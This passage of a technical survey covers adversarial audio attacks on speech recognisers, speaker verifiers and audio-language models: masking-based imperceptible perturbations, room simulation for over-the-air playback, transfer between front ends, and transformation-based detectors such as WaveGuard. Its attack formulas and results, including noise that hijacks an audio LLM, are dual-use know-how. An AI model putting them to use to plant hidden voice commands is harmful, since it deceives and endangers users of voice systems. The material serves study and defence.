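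3. It adds up the energy that each masker can hide and the energy that is inaudible even in silence. With Tⱼ(k) as the limit set by masker j at frequency k, the threshold is θ(k) = 10 · log₁₀(10^(ATH(k)/10) + Σⱼ 10^(Tⱼ(k)/10)).

Noise-like maskers hide more sound than pure tones do. Qin and colleagues treat every masker as a tone, so their threshold is conservative.

The attack then penalises the perturbation wherever its level p_δ(k), on the same scale, exceeds the threshold:

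ℓ_θ = average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θ(k), 0)

A component 5 dB over the threshold adds 5 to the sum, and a component 20 dB under it adds nothing. The attack can therefore use all the energy it likes below the threshold. The full loss adds this penalty to Lingvo's own loss for the target sentence y:

ℓ = ℓ_net(f(x + δ), y) + α · ℓ_θ

The attack still optimises the waveform δ. The gradient of the penalty passes back to the samples through the Fourier transform, as the gradient of a recogniser's loss does. The logarithm in the decibel levels made the gradient unstable, so the researchers compared powers instead.

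Qin and colleagues split the search into two stages because minimising both terms from the start worked badly. A large perturbation is hard to push under the threshold while it also has to fool the network. For the first 1,000 iterations, α is zero and the attack takes sign-gradient steps within a norm bound that shrinks by a fifth after each success. For the next 4,000, the attack removes the bound and adds the penalty, starting at α = 0.05. Every 20 iterations it raises α by a fifth if Lingvo outputs the target, and every 50 it lowers α by a fifth if Lingvo doesn't. In this second stage, the perturbation can grow under loud speech but has to shrink elsewhere.

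The attack produced the exact target sentence for all 1,000 recordings, each with a different target of about the same length as the original. Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered sentences without error. For the listening study, the researchers recruited 80 people online, excluded three who failed control questions, and used 100 of the recordings.

| Question | Original | Carlini and Wagner's method | Masked perturbation |
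|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single recording | 19% | 66% | 23% |
| Judged it identical to the original | 85% | 24% | 76% |
| Chose the original as more natural | – | 82% | 66% |

The difference between 19% and 23% isn't statistically significant, so someone who hears only the altered recording would probably notice nothing. But the perturbation isn't strictly inaudible, because people who compared the two recordings side by side chose the original 66% of the time, against 50% for guessing.

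### Scaling the gradient, or weighting the samples

A year earlier, *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* had used the hearing thresholds of MP3 compression against Kaldi. This recogniser's network estimates the probabilities of speech sounds, and a separate decoder searches for the likeliest words. The attack has no penalty term and scales the gradient instead. For every frame t and frequency k, it computes how much room the perturbation has left:

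Φ(t, k) = H(t, k) − D(t, k) + λ

H is the hearing threshold, D is the current level of the perturbation, and λ is an extra allowance in decibels. The algorithm sets negative values to zero, rescales the rest to lie between 0 and 1, and multiplies the gradient at the spectrum by the result. A component therefore stops growing once its level reaches H + λ. A second factor, fixed in advance, favours changes at frequencies where the hearing threshold is high.

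The attack can also use forced alignment to choose where in the recording to place each sound of the target phrase. Forced alignment is a standard training tool that finds the best match in time between a recording and a text. The table shows the effect of both additions after 500 iterations on speech, with λ = 20 dB. The word error rate compares Kaldi's output with the attacker's phrase, so low values mean success.

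| Version | Word error rate | Mean excess over the hearing threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient descent | 1.43% | 11.62 dB |
| With hearing thresholds | 64.29% | 7.04 dB |
| With thresholds and forced alignment | 36.43% | 5.49 dB |

With λ = 0 the error rate was 138%, because Kaldi often transcribed the original words as well. But when the attack could run for up to 5,000 iterations and stop at the first success, it failed on at most nine recordings in 100 at any of the three allowances tested, including zero. The thresholds therefore slow the attack more than they prevent it. Even at λ = 0, some of the perturbation was above the threshold, because a change at one frequency also affects neighbouring frequencies.

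Twenty-two listeners transcribed the altered speech about as accurately as the original, with error rates of 12.61% and 12.59%, and none made out the hidden phrase. In a separate test of sound quality, 27 listeners rated the recordings made with thresholds higher than those made without them, but usually lower than the originals. Qin and colleagues warn against comparing the two attacks directly because the recognisers differ so much.

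Szurley and Kolter wanted to avoid the unstable gradients of both methods. They give each frequency f in frame n a weight that falls as the masking threshold tₙ(f) rises:

L_percep = (1/2N) · Σₙ Σ_f wₙ(f) · |δₙ(f)|², with wₙ(f) = 10^(−0.06 · tₙ(f))

Raising the threshold by 10 dB cuts the weight to a quarter. The formula contains no logarithm of the perturbation, and the power of a Fourier component is a sum of products of samples. The inner sum for each frame therefore equals δₙᵀGₙδₙ, where δₙ now holds the samples and the matrix Gₙ depends only on the original recording. The attacker computes Gₙ once and can then evaluate the penalty without a Fourier transform. Unlike the hinge penalty, this one slightly penalizes even inaudible energy.

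Szurley and Kolter minimise a weighted sum of this penalty and DeepSpeech's loss. They made DeepSpeech output "open the door" for all 100 test recordings, both with and without the penalty. The penalty made the perturbation stronger, lowering the SNR from 27.9 to 24.1 dB, but it raised the score from 3.3 to 4.0 on PESQ, a program that predicts how good speech sounds on a scale up to 4.5. They did not run a listening test.

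### Averaging the loss over simulated rooms

All these results come from files fed straight into a recogniser. When a loudspeaker plays the recording, the microphone picks up the direct sound and then echoes from the walls and furniture. The room impulse response h describes this pattern: it is what the microphone would record if the loudspeaker played a single click. Each recorded sample is a weighted sum of the current sample and many earlier ones:

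x_h(n) = Σₘ h(m) · x(n − m)

Suppose there is one echo, two samples late and half as strong, so that h = [1, 0, 0.5]. The frame [1, 0, −1, 0] then becomes [1, 0, −0.5, 0, −0.5, 0], and its last two samples spill into the next frame. For a steady tone at the frame's frequency, the echo arrives half a cycle late and halves the amplitude, while at twice that frequency it arrives a full cycle late and raises the amplitude by half.

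Short echoes multiply each frequency in the spectrogram by a fixed factor, which becomes a constant shift after taking the logarithm. Longer echoes smear energy into later frames. If sound in a room takes 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB, it fades by only 3.6 dB during a 25-millisecond frame, so most of the smearing crosses frame boundaries.

The remedy is the one that Carlini and Wagner used for random noise, an average over the distortions the attacker expects. With r as the impulse response of a random room and * as the weighted sum above, Qin and colleagues solve

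minimise the average over r of ℓ_net(f((x + δ) * r), y), subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Each step draws one random room and follows the gradient through it, which is easy to compute because the room's effect is a sum of samples with fixed weights. A simulator calculates the echoes from the room's dimensions, the positions of the loudspeaker and microphone, and the reverberation time. The search first finds a small perturbation that works in one room, then raises ε by 300 or 400 units and continues until the same perturbation works in ten random rooms. To make the attack hard to hear as well, Qin and colleagues add the masking penalty, which they still compute from the clean recording so that the threshold stays fixed.

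The search used 1,000 simulated rooms and the test used 100 others, with 100 recordings. The correct output is the original sentence in the first row of the table and the attacker's sentence in the other rows.

| Recording | Exact sentence | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered speech | 31.37% | 15.42% |
| Masking only | 0% | – |
| Rooms only, ε raised by 300 | 62.96% | 14.45% |
| Rooms only, ε raised by 400 | 64.64% | 13.83% |
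| Rooms and masking | 49.65% | 22.98% |

The masked perturbations always worked when the audio was supplied as a file, but never in a simulated room. Optimising them for rooms made them audible again. All listeners heard noise in the recordings optimised for rooms alone, and 83% heard it in those that also used masking, compared with 6% for unaltered speech. Listeners who compared the two optimised versions still found the masked one less distorted 91% of the time. But for 19% of the recordings, the search with masking found no version that worked in eight of ten random rooms.

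### Real loudspeakers and microphones

Qin and colleagues succeeded only in simulated rooms, and they say their recordings don't yet work fully over the air. *Robust Audio Adversarial Example for a Physical Attack* had already reported success with a real loudspeaker, but Qin and colleagues say that this attack was limited to phrases of two or three words and that one of its perturbations was stronger than the original sound.

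Szurley and Kolter tested their attack in an anechoic chamber, which absorbs echoes, so the test included the effects of the loudspeakers and microphone but not those of a room. When they played the speech and the perturbation through two loudspeakers about 15 centimetres from the microphone, DeepSpeech with a language model output the target phrase in three of four trials. With one loudspeaker, the transcripts were on average far from the target.

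*Imperio* (Schönherr, Eisenhofer and colleagues, 2019) attacked Kaldi in ordinary rooms without measuring them beforehand. They added the room to the network as an extra layer and drew a new simulated room every ten steps, with walls up to 15 metres long and reverberation times up to one second. They made 20 recordings for each setting, played each one five times, and counted those that Kaldi transcribed without error as the target phrase. Their segmental SNR is the average SNR over short stretches of the recording.

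| Reverberation time | Length of simulated response | Hearing thresholds | Word error rate | Successful | Segmental SNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 s | 512 samples | no | 42.2% | 5 of 20 | 7.6 dB |
| 0.42 s | 8,192 samples | no | 33.3% | 2 of 20 | 3.2 dB |
| 0.65 s | 512 samples | no | 91.6% | 0 of 20 | 7.6 dB |
| 0.65 s | 8,192 samples | no | 68.7% | 2 of 20 | 3.2 dB |
| 0.42 s | 512 samples | yes | 70.0% | 0 of 20 | 11.5 dB |
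| 0.42 s | 8,192 samples | yes | 69.6% | 2 of 20 | 5.5 dB |

A perturbation at an SNR of 3.2 dB is large, with about 70% of the speech's amplitude. Schönherr and colleagues point out that an attacker can make many recordings and needs only one that works. They found recordings that worked in a lecture room, a meeting room and an office. One worked when played from a loudspeaker outside the office with the door open.

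They also conclude that an attacker does better with simulations of random rooms than with simulations tailored to the real one. The average word error rates support this, but each approach produced the same number of successful recordings, six in total across speech, music and birdsong.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (Ettenhofer, Schulze and Pizzi, 2023) accounts for masking and room acoustics in a single search rather than in successive stages. At every step, a neural network generates new room responses, and the attack tries the perturbation in eight of them at once. It also shifts each copy by a random delay, because a live recogniser won't cut the sound into frames at the same points as the attacker did. The next section describes AudioFool, an attack built to tolerate such shifts. The researchers tested their attack in simulated rooms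 and in an office at distances of 0.5 to 3 metres, and had 25 listeners rate the audio. Adding the masking model improved the SNR and the listeners' ratings but raised the word error rate, the same trade-off as in the earlier work. The paper also cites another group's attack that worked at up to 6 metres without a line of sight between loudspeaker and microphone, and that disguised some perturbations as background sounds such as bird chirps.

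Other simulated distortions can sometimes replace a room simulator. Sadasivan, Feizi and colleagues (2025), in *Attacker's Noise Can Manipulate Your Audio-based LLM in the Real World*, computed four-second noises that make Qwen2-Audio, a language model with audio input, output a chosen phrase. They played the noise on a laptop and recorded it with a phone. Noise computed without simulated distortions never worked, and neither did noise computed with random time shifts, alone or with added noise. Success rose to 70% with time shifts and random deletion of frequency bands, and to 100% with all three distortions. These percentages come from ten runs of the model with different random seeds, so they are weak evidence of how the attack would work in other rooms or on other devices. The noise could reach a tenth of full scale, with no speech to mask it, and the researchers ran no listening test.

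For attacks on speaker verification, *Over-the-Air Adversarial Attack Detection* (2025) replaces the room simulator with a neural network that imitates particular pairs of playback and recording devices.

The 2026 vocoder attack by Liao and colleagues also worked over the air, using the same procedure as for digital files and no simulated rooms. Its goal was easier, since any wrong transcript counted as a success. The test was also mild, with three speakers, a fixed volume, and phones facing the loudspeaker indoors.

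### What compression and playback remove

An MP3 encoder can discard the parts of a sound that fall below the masking threshold, including a perturbation placed just below it. MP3 encoding distorted the hidden phrases in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, but Kaldi still didn't recover the original sentences. Eisenhofer and colleagues used the same principle as a defence, deleting everything below the hearing threshold before recognition and retraining Kaldi on what was left. Attackers who knew about the filter could still succeed, but only with perturbations that listeners clearly heard. A later section covers compression as a defence.

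Playback removes much of the same energy for different reasons. With the masking penalty, most of Szurley and Kolter's perturbation moved to high frequencies, where hearing is less sensitive, and this shift was strongest in the pauses. Recording equipment also loses sensitivity near the top of its range, and for their loudspeaker tests they had to filter out everything above 7,500 Hz. Background noise can drown out what is left, and echoes of the speech itself probably can too. In a room where sound takes 0.42 seconds to fade by 60 dB, the echo of a loud vowel takes 0.14 seconds to fall by 20 dB. Until then, it can cover a perturbation that started 20 dB below the vowel.

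A perturbation that survives playback may still fail if the recording is then altered. When Sadasivan and colleagues supplied their noise directly as a file, it still worked after they changed its sampling rate by 20% in either direction. After a phone had recorded the noise, every change of sampling rate they tried reduced its success to zero.

Attackers can avoid part of this conflict with changes that people hear but don't find suspicious. In *Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) pass the recording through short learned filters instead of adding noise, so the change resembles natural reverberation.

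## Whether a perturbation survives a change of input representation

An attacker who computes a perturbation on one model and tries it on another may not know what front end the target has. Published experiments on this situation ask three different questions:

- Does an attack on a table of features still work once the attacker has turned the table into sound?
- Does the rebuilt sound also fool a model with a different front end?
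- Does a perturbation of the samples, computed through one front end, fool a model with another?

Converting features to sound can weaken an attack or cause errors unrelated to it. If an experiment perturbs features, converts them to sound and then tests a second model, the results therefore mix the effects of the conversion with those of the new front end. Perturbing the waveform samples directly avoids this problem because no conversion is needed.

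### When a perturbation should transfer

Suppose the attacker has model A and wants to fool model B. Let F_A be A's front end and ℓ_A the loss that its network computes from the features, so that J_A(x) = ℓ_A(F_A(x)). The chain rule gives the gradient with respect to the samples:

∇J_A(x) = D_A(x)ᵀ · ∇ℓ_A(F_A(x))

The matrix D_A(x) holds the derivative of every feature with respect to every sample. Model B has a front end, a matrix and a gradient of its own, and for a small δ its loss becomes

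J_B(x + δ) ≈ J_B(x) + ∇J_B(x) · δ

If δ has length ε and points along A's gradient, B's loss rises by about

ε · ‖∇J_B(x)‖ · cos θ

where θ is the angle between the two gradients. Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026), in *TransferBreaker*, use this approximation for a public speech recogniser and a private version that someone has trained further. Their two models share a front end, but the argument doesn't depend on that. It only requires that the two waveform gradients, each carried back through its own front end, point in similar directions.

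An attack computed on B itself has a cosine of 1. With a cosine of 0.5, the attacker needs twice the amplitude (6 dB more) for the same first-order effect, and with a cosine of 0.1, ten times the amplitude (20 dB more). Even 0.1 would be a strong resemblance, because two unrelated directions in the space of 110,250-sample clips typically have a cosine of about 0.003.

The cosine is also the same whichever model the attacker starts from, so it cannot explain why small perturbations along the gradient might transfer well from A to B but badly from B to A. B's loss may be steeper, for example, or its decisions may have smaller margins.

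The front end restricts the directions the gradient can take. In the earlier example with the frame [1, 0, −1, 0], a step of 0.1 along the gradient of the power raised it from 4 to 4.84. A raw-waveform model that computes the second sample minus the fourth has the gradient [0, 1, 0, −1]. A sign step of 0.1 along this gradient gives [1, 0.1, −1, −0.1], which raises that model's output by 0.2 but raises the power only to 4.04. The step mostly shifts the phase of the component, so the output of a model that receives only powers hardly changes.

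For the five-second music clips of Koerich and colleagues, the gradient of a mel-spectrogram network lies in a space of at most 27,584 dimensions out of 110,250. If the gradient of a raw-waveform network were unrelated to that space, about a quarter of its squared length would fall inside it, and the cosine between the two gradients could not exceed about 0.5. A mel model and an MFCC model with the same frames are more closely related, because the front end calculates MFCCs from mel energies, so any change to the MFCCs also changes the mel energies. But even two models with identical front ends can have very different gradients, because the gradients also depend on the networks' weights.

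### From attacked spectrograms to a raw-waveform network

Koerich and colleagues tested whether audio reconstructed from an attacked spectrogram fools a network that takes waveform samples as input. They trained on two thirds of the GTZAN excerpts and tested on the rest. They split each excerpt into 21 overlapping clips and combined the network's predictions for the clips by majority vote or by summing its outputs.

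The spectrogram network has four convolutional layers. The waveform network has five, the first of which is the fixed bank of gammatone filters. The researchers attacked the spectrogram network with FGSM and BIM, combined the altered magnitudes with the original phases, and fed the resulting audio to the waveform network. The table shows accuracy. Random guessing would give 10%.

| Network and input | Clean | One-step attack | Iterated attack |
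|---|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram network, altered mel spectrograms | 81.87% | 19.32% | 12.09% |
| Spectrogram network, altered magnitude spectrograms | 75.84% | 17.35% | 11.58% |
| Waveform network, sound rebuilt from the altered magnitudes | 77.99% | 27.91% | 33.35% |

The first two rows use the majority vote and the last uses the sum, but this choice changes no figure by more than two points. The conversion to sound did not cause the drop in the last row. When the researchers converted unaltered magnitude spectrograms back to sound using the saved phases, the SNR was above 90 dB and the waveform network scored 78.29%.

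Without the original phases, even unaltered mel spectrograms produced sound with an SNR of only 8.7 dB, which the researchers considered too noisy to test on the waveform network. They report SNRs of 43 and 44 dB for the attacked mel versions, but they measured these against the rebuilt clean sound instead of the original and call them misleading.

The iterated attack did more damage than the one-step attack to the network that supplied the gradients, but less to the waveform network. The effect on the waveform network may have been weaker because the iterated perturbation was quieter, with an SNR of 20.2 dB against 14.6 dB, or about half the amplitude. Repeated steps may also fit a perturbation more closely to the network under attack, making it less effective on other networks. The experiment doesn't separate these two explanations.

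The researchers also did not test how well the waveform network performs under ordinary noise at these levels. Subramanian, Benetos and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks in Sound Event Classification*, found that white noise at 20 dB succeeded as an attack in 21% of cases across five sound classifiers. Although their networks and sounds were different, the figure suggests that noise explains some, but probably not all, of the 45-to-50-point drop.

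The choice of data may also have made the networks easier to fool. Kereliuk and colleagues found that GTZAN's faulty files and repeated artists inflate accuracy. Koerich and colleagues used the dataset unchanged, reasoning that they were studying vulnerability, not accuracy. But networks that recognise incidental properties of recordings may be unusually fragile, and two networks trained on the same flawed data may share that fragility.

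The experiment doesn't show whether the attack still fools the spectrogram network after conversion to audio. The researchers gave the altered spectrograms directly to that network and don't report recomputing them from the rebuilt audio. They also tested only one direction of transfer, from spectrograms to samples. All four people in a listening test noticed the perturbations, which most of them described as a small background noise.

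### From one set of features to another

A change from mel spectra to MFCCs is milder. In *Fooling End-to-End Speaker Verification with Adversarial Examples*, Kreuk, Adi and colleagues (2018) attacked a recurrent network that turns each recording into a vector and compares that vector with the average vector of the claimed speaker's earlier recordings. They trained separate versions on mel spectra and on MFCCs, altered the features with FGSM, and rebuilt the sound with the Griffin–Lim algorithm.

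On YOHO, a speaker verification dataset, attacks applied directly to the input features cut accuracy from 85.5% to 37.5% for the mel network and from 87.5% to 25.75% for the MFCC network. Audio rebuilt from the attacked mel spectra lowered the MFCC network's accuracy from 81% to 62.25% and raised the rate at which it accepted impostors from 16% to 46%.

The 81% and 16% are a good baseline because they come from clean speech that went through the same conversion. But the MFCC network accepted only 4.88% of impostors on the original recordings, so the conversion alone more than tripled the rate. If distortion makes this network accept more impostors, the further rise to 46% doesn't prove that the perturbation still pushed voices towards the claimed speaker.

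Accuracy also fell much less than in the direct attack on the mel network, by 19 points rather than 48. The researchers don't report how the mel network performed on the rebuilt sound, so either the conversion or the new features could have weakened the attack.

In another test, the two networks differed in training data as well as features. Perturbations from a mel network trained on NTIMIT, a collection of telephone speech, lowered the accuracy of the YOHO-trained MFCC network from 81.55% to 58.93%. This drop is slightly larger than in the previous test, even though the networks had less in common. However, the two tests also used different recordings.

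In a listening test, people correctly identified which of two versions matched a third sound 54% of the time, against 50% for guessing. Both versions had been through Griffin–Lim, so the result doesn't show how close either one was to the original recording.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on GMM i-vector based Speaker Verification Systems*, avoided Griffin–Lim by reusing the original phases. They attacked an older kind of verification system, which summarises a voice statistically as an i-vector. One version took log magnitude spectra from 8-millisecond frames and another took MFCCs from 25-millisecond frames. A third system used MFCCs with a neural network that summarises a voice as an x-vector.

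The table gives the equal error rate, the error rate at the threshold where the system wrongly accepts and wrongly rejects equal shares of speakers. The number ε is the size of the FGSM step in the features.

| Source → target | No attack | ε = 1 | ε = 5 | ε = 10 | ε = 20 | ε = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-spectrum i-vector → MFCC i-vector | 7.2% | 13.8% | 50.0% | 69.0% | 74.6% | 74.6% |
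| MFCC i-vector → MFCC x-vector | 6.6% | 14.1% | 57.4% | 74.3% | 60.9% | 54.1% |
| Log-spectrum i-vector → MFCC x-vector | 6.6% | 9.5% | 25.5% | 37.5% | 43.9% | 48.5% |

Noise that made the scores meaningless would leave the equal error rate near 50%. At 74.6%, the system tends to score impostors higher than genuine speakers, so the perturbation must have kept much of its direction despite the change from log spectra to MFCCs. The experiments of Koerich and colleagues and of Kreuk and colleagues provide no such proof.

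When both the features and the kind of system changed, the rate stayed below 50%, so noise could account for much of the increase. The acceptance of impostors rose by around 30 percentage points, and Li and colleagues argue that noise alone doesn't cause such a rise. The conversion effect in the other speaker study shows that this argument doesn't hold for every system.

Quiet perturbations transferred poorly. In a listening test with perturbations of size ε = 1, eight people did no better than chance at telling altered recordings from originals. At the same ε, the log-spectrum system had an equal error rate of 99.95% when attacked directly, but the transferred attack only raised the MFCC system's rate from 7.2% to 13.8%. Transfer was strongest at ε = 20, where people could hear slight noise.

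The rows don't show whether a change of features matters more than a change of model. Only the altered log spectra had to be converted to audio, while the x-vector system in the middle row received the altered MFCCs directly. A step of ε = 1 in log spectra also isn't equivalent to the same step in MFCCs.

### Waveform perturbations through another front end

Subramanian and colleagues come closest to changing only the input representation. Two of their five sound classifiers are versions of the same convolutional network, DenseNet; one takes log mel spectrograms and the other takes raw samples. The other three, VGG13, CRNN and GCNN, take log mel spectrograms. The researchers perturbed the samples of 246 recordings using DeepFool and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, both of which look for the smallest change that succeeds. Both methods almost always fooled the network under attack.

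The next table shows how often those perturbations also fooled each of the other networks.

| Attack computed on | VGG13 | CRNN | GCNN | DenseNet, log mel | DenseNet, samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG13 | – | 5.89% | 6.30% | 0.20% | 0% |
| CRNN | 5.69% | – | 4.88% | 0.41% | 0% |
| GCNN | 9.96% | 6.71% | – | 0.41% | 0% |
| DenseNet, log mel | 1.02% | 0.81% | 1.63% | – | 0.20% |
| DenseNet, samples | 3.05% | 2.03% | 2.85% | 0.61% | – |

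With 246 recordings and two attacks, 0.20% corresponds to one success and 0.61% to three, so almost no perturbations transferred between the two DenseNets in either direction.

Subramanian and colleagues take the zeros in the last column as a sign that similar input representations help transfer, but the bottom row is evidence against this. Perturbations from the raw-waveform DenseNet fooled VGG13, CRNN and GCNN about two to three times as often as those from the log-mel DenseNet, even though these three models take the same kind of input as the log-mel DenseNet.

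The perturbations probably transferred so rarely because they were extremely quiet. The attacks on the raw-waveform DenseNet had SNRs of 42 to 46 dB, and those on the log-mel version about 55 dB. Each perturbation stops just beyond the decision boundary of the network it was computed on, so it can fool a second network only if that network's boundary is at least as close in the same direction. This was rarely the case, even for networks with the same input. The near-zero transfer rates rule out gradients that match almost perfectly, but the gradients could still have a cosine similarity of 0.1, and a perturbation 20 dB stronger might have transferred.

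*AudioFool* (Fakih, Kanj and colleagues, 2023) reports far more transfer, with a single perturbation for all recordings. Its two networks recognise 35 spoken words and a noise class in one-second recordings sampled at 8,000 Hz. One network takes raw samples, while the other takes MFCCs and adds a recurrent layer. Both are right about 92% of the time on clean speech.

The researchers searched for universal perturbations in two ways. The first adjusts the samples. The second sets every phase to zero and adjusts only the strengths of the frequencies. An inverse Fourier transform turns these strengths into a short sound, which repeats until it fills the recording. Shifting the repeated sound by one full repetition leaves it unchanged, which helps an attacker who can't predict when someone will speak. The researchers chose the length of the short sound so that the attack would tolerate delays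 of up to 30 milliseconds, about the time sound takes to travel 10 metres.

The percentages are the shares of recordings on which the network's answer changed.

| Attack computed on | Search over | MFCC network | Raw-waveform network |
|---|---|---|---|
| MFCC network | samples | 74% | 78% |
| Raw-waveform network | samples | 60% | 73% |
| MFCC network | frequencies | 53% | 95.4% |
| Raw-waveform network | frequencies | 51% | 95.7% |

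The waveform perturbation computed through MFCCs fooled the raw-waveform network slightly more often than the one computed on that network itself. Taken at face value, these results show no loss in the attack's success rate when the perturbation moved from MFCCs to the raw waveform, but a drop of 14 points when it moved the other way.

But the two bottom rows suggest that the attacks may simply have drowned out the speech. In those rows the result depends almost entirely on the network under test rather than the one that supplied the gradients, and a sound that masked the speech would produce the same pattern. The energy of the attacks peaks near 500 and 1,000 Hz, where speech is also strong. Fakih and colleagues don't give the SNR behind these percentages or the effect of equally loud noise, so the table is weak evidence that the two gradients were aligned. The 14-point gap is the best sign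 that the source network mattered at all.

The paper describes the frequency search as more potent, but that holds only for the raw-waveform network. On the MFCC network, perturbing the samples worked better than the frequency search by 21 points. The frequency search was faster, finding a good attack on the first pass, while the search over samples needed about five passes. The frequency search's perturbations were also less sensitive to shifts in time.

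Results for detectors of synthetic speech fall between these two extremes. In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Audio DeepFake Detection*, Kawa, Plata and Syga (2022) perturbed the audio files directly and tested the perturbations on other detectors. Two of their three detectors, LCNN and SpecRNet, take cepstral coefficients that resemble MFCCs but come from filters evenly spaced in hertz. The third, RawNet3, takes waveform samples. On clean files, each has an equal error rate of 2% to 3%.

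Attacks made on one cepstral detector and applied to the other raised the equal error rate to an average of 20% in one direction and 32% in the other. Between the cepstral detectors and RawNet3, the averages were only 6% to 11%. Kawa and colleagues first suspected that attacks transferred better between the cepstral detectors because they shared a front end. However, repeating the attacks with MFCCs gave comparable results, and they concluded that the reason was the two networks' similar size.

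The test doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The paper doesn't specify whether the features changed for one detector or both, and if both changed, the two still shared a front end. RawNet3 takes raw input, unlike the others, but it also has more than 30 times as many parameters. It is also harder to fool. A one-step attack computed on RawNet3 itself raised its error rate only to about 21%, so the 8% to 11% from transferred one-step attacks is less of a failure to transfer than it looks.

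Transfer here also depended on where the attack stopped. The FAB attack searches for a minimal change, and its perturbations computed on RawNet3 left both cepstral detectors at their clean error rates. One-step perturbations computed on the same network raised SpecRNet's error rate to as much as 21%.

### Transfer between models with the same representation

Even if an attacker knows the target's representation, the choice of representation may affect how well attacks transfer between networks. *From Environmental Sound Representation to Robustness of 2D CNN Models* (Esmaeilpour, Cardinal and Koerich, 2022) compared MFCCs, magnitude spectrograms and wavelet transforms as inputs on three collections of everyday sounds. A wavelet transform compares the sound with stretched and shortened copies of one short wave, so it locates high frequencies more precisely in time than low ones.

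The researchers turned each representation into a 128-by-128-pixel image and trained three image networks on it: ResNet-18, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. They altered the images with six attacks, then gave each network the images that had fooled another network with the same representation. On average across all pairs of networks and all three collections, 58% of the attacks transferred with MFCCs, 62% with magnitude spectrograms and 69% with wavelets. The researchers recommend MFCCs for limiting transfer.

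The difference is modest, and the networks' accuracy could also explain it. On UrbanSound8K, ResNet-18 recognised about 70% of the sounds from MFCCs, over 90% from magnitude spectrograms and up to 95% from wavelets, so the networks with the least transfer were also the least accurate.

Esmaeilpour and colleagues kept their attacks in the images, so their results don't show how well an attack on one representation works on another, or whether it would work as a recording. They consider the conversion to sound unproblematic because they regard a spectrogram and its signal as fully interchangeable, but magnitudes and MFCCs are not fully interchangeable with the signal. A later section describes an experiment that removed the MFCC step from speech recognisers.

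They also attacked networks that take raw samples, which lowered performance by 30% on average. Multiplying the altered recordings by a small random factor restored the correct labels. They concluded that waveform attacks are fragile, unlike attacks on spectrograms. But the universal perturbations of Abdoli and colleagues changed the predictions of raw-waveform networks on more than 80% of new recordings. The fragile attacks probably failed because they barely crossed the decision boundary, as in the experiments with the two DenseNets.

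### Large speech models

Most of the networks in these experiments are small and choose among a few dozen classes at most. In their vocoder study, Liao and colleagues also tested large recognisers with different front ends. They computed waveform attacks on Whisper-small, which takes log mel spectrograms, and ran the altered recordings through recognisers built on HuBERT and wav2vec 2.0, which take waveform samples. Most of these attacks transferred poorly, often leaving the word error rate close to that of clean speech. The vocoder attack transferred better, but it doesn't add a small δ to the recording.

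The poor transfer doesn't show that the front end was responsible, because Whisper also differs from the other two models in architecture, training data and how it produces text. Any of these differences could make its gradient point in a different direction from theirs.

Transfer is much stronger when the models share their weights as well as their front end. Nafez and colleagues computed perturbations on four public recognisers, at SNRs of at least 27 dB, and tested them on versions that they had trained further on Polish, Portuguese or Arabic. The average word error rate rose from 16.4% to 92.6%. The attack worked both on the two Whisper models and on the other two recognisers, which take waveform samples. On Polish, the further-trained versions of Whisper-medium and a large wav2vec 2.0 model both had word error rates of about 86% under attack. The experiment did not test transfer from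 one kind of input to the other.

Nafez and colleagues trained the private version of Whisper-medium on perturbations computed on the public version, leaving the front end unchanged, and the Polish error rate under attack fell from 86.7% to 22.4%. This fits the idea that transfer depends on how strongly the second model responds to changes along the first model's gradient, although the training may have changed other things too.

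A shared input representation doesn't guarantee transfer, even between closely related models. *Are Deep Speech Denoising Models Robust to Adversarial Noise?* (2025) tested attacks on networks that remove noise from speech, using perturbations below the threshold of hearing. The attacks didn't transfer between three versions of Demucs, all of which take waveform samples as input. They also didn't transfer from Demucs to FSN+, which works on spectrograms, but the change of representation may not be the reason, since transfer also failed without it.

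None of these three studies from 2025 and 2026 isolates the effect of the front end. To do that, researchers would have to train the same large recogniser once on log mel spectrograms and once on waveform samples. They would then test each version on waveform perturbations made against the other, at several loudness levels, with equally loud noise as a control.

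## Defences that pass the audio through another representation

Many perturbations stop working when a different front end processes the sound. A defender can exploit this by converting a recording x to a compressed or perceptual representation and back, which gives a new recording g(x). Ideally, the conversion preserves the speech but not the perturbation. The defender can then purify the input by giving the model g(x) instead of x, or detect an attack by running the model on both and comparing the outputs.

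*WaveGuard* is a detector for speech recognisers. With C(x) as the transcript of x, it raises an alarm when

CER(C(x), C(g(x))) > t

The character error rate (CER) is the number of single-character edits needed to turn one transcript into the other, divided by the length of the longer one. The method assumes that a small change to the audio leaves the transcript of ordinary speech roughly the same, but changes the transcript of an adversarial recording much more, because such a recording often only just produces the target phrase.

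### WaveGuard's transformations

The researchers tried five conversions:

- Quantisation rounds every sample to 6 bits, or 64 levels instead of 65,536.
- Downsampling reduces 16,000 samples a second to 6,000 and interpolates back, which removes everything above 3,000 Hz.
- Filtering weakens the frequencies far above and far below the middle of the recording's spectrum.
- Mel extraction and inversion computes a mel spectrogram with 80 bands and rebuilds the sound from it.
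- Linear predictive coding (LPC) describes each 25-millisecond window by a filter with 20 coefficients, which stands for the shape of the vocal tract, and rebuilds the sound by passing random noise through that filter.

They tested the detector on 100 clean recordings and on adversarial versions of them made with four attacks. Three attacks were targeted: Carlini and Wagner's, and the masked and room-robust attacks of Qin and colleagues. The fourth was an untargeted universal perturbation. The table shows the detector's accuracy, for which guessing would score 50%.

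| Transformation | Carlini and Wagner | Masked | Room-robust | Universal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantisation | 98.5% | 99% | 95% | 88% |
| Downsampling | 100% | 100% | 100% | 88% |
| Filtering | 99.5% | 100% | 100% | 86% |
| Mel inversion | 100% | 100% | 100% | 92% |
| LPC | 100% | 100% | 100% | 83% |

The universal perturbation is harder to detect because it garbles the original words instead of replacing them with an unrelated phrase, so the two transcripts have more in common.

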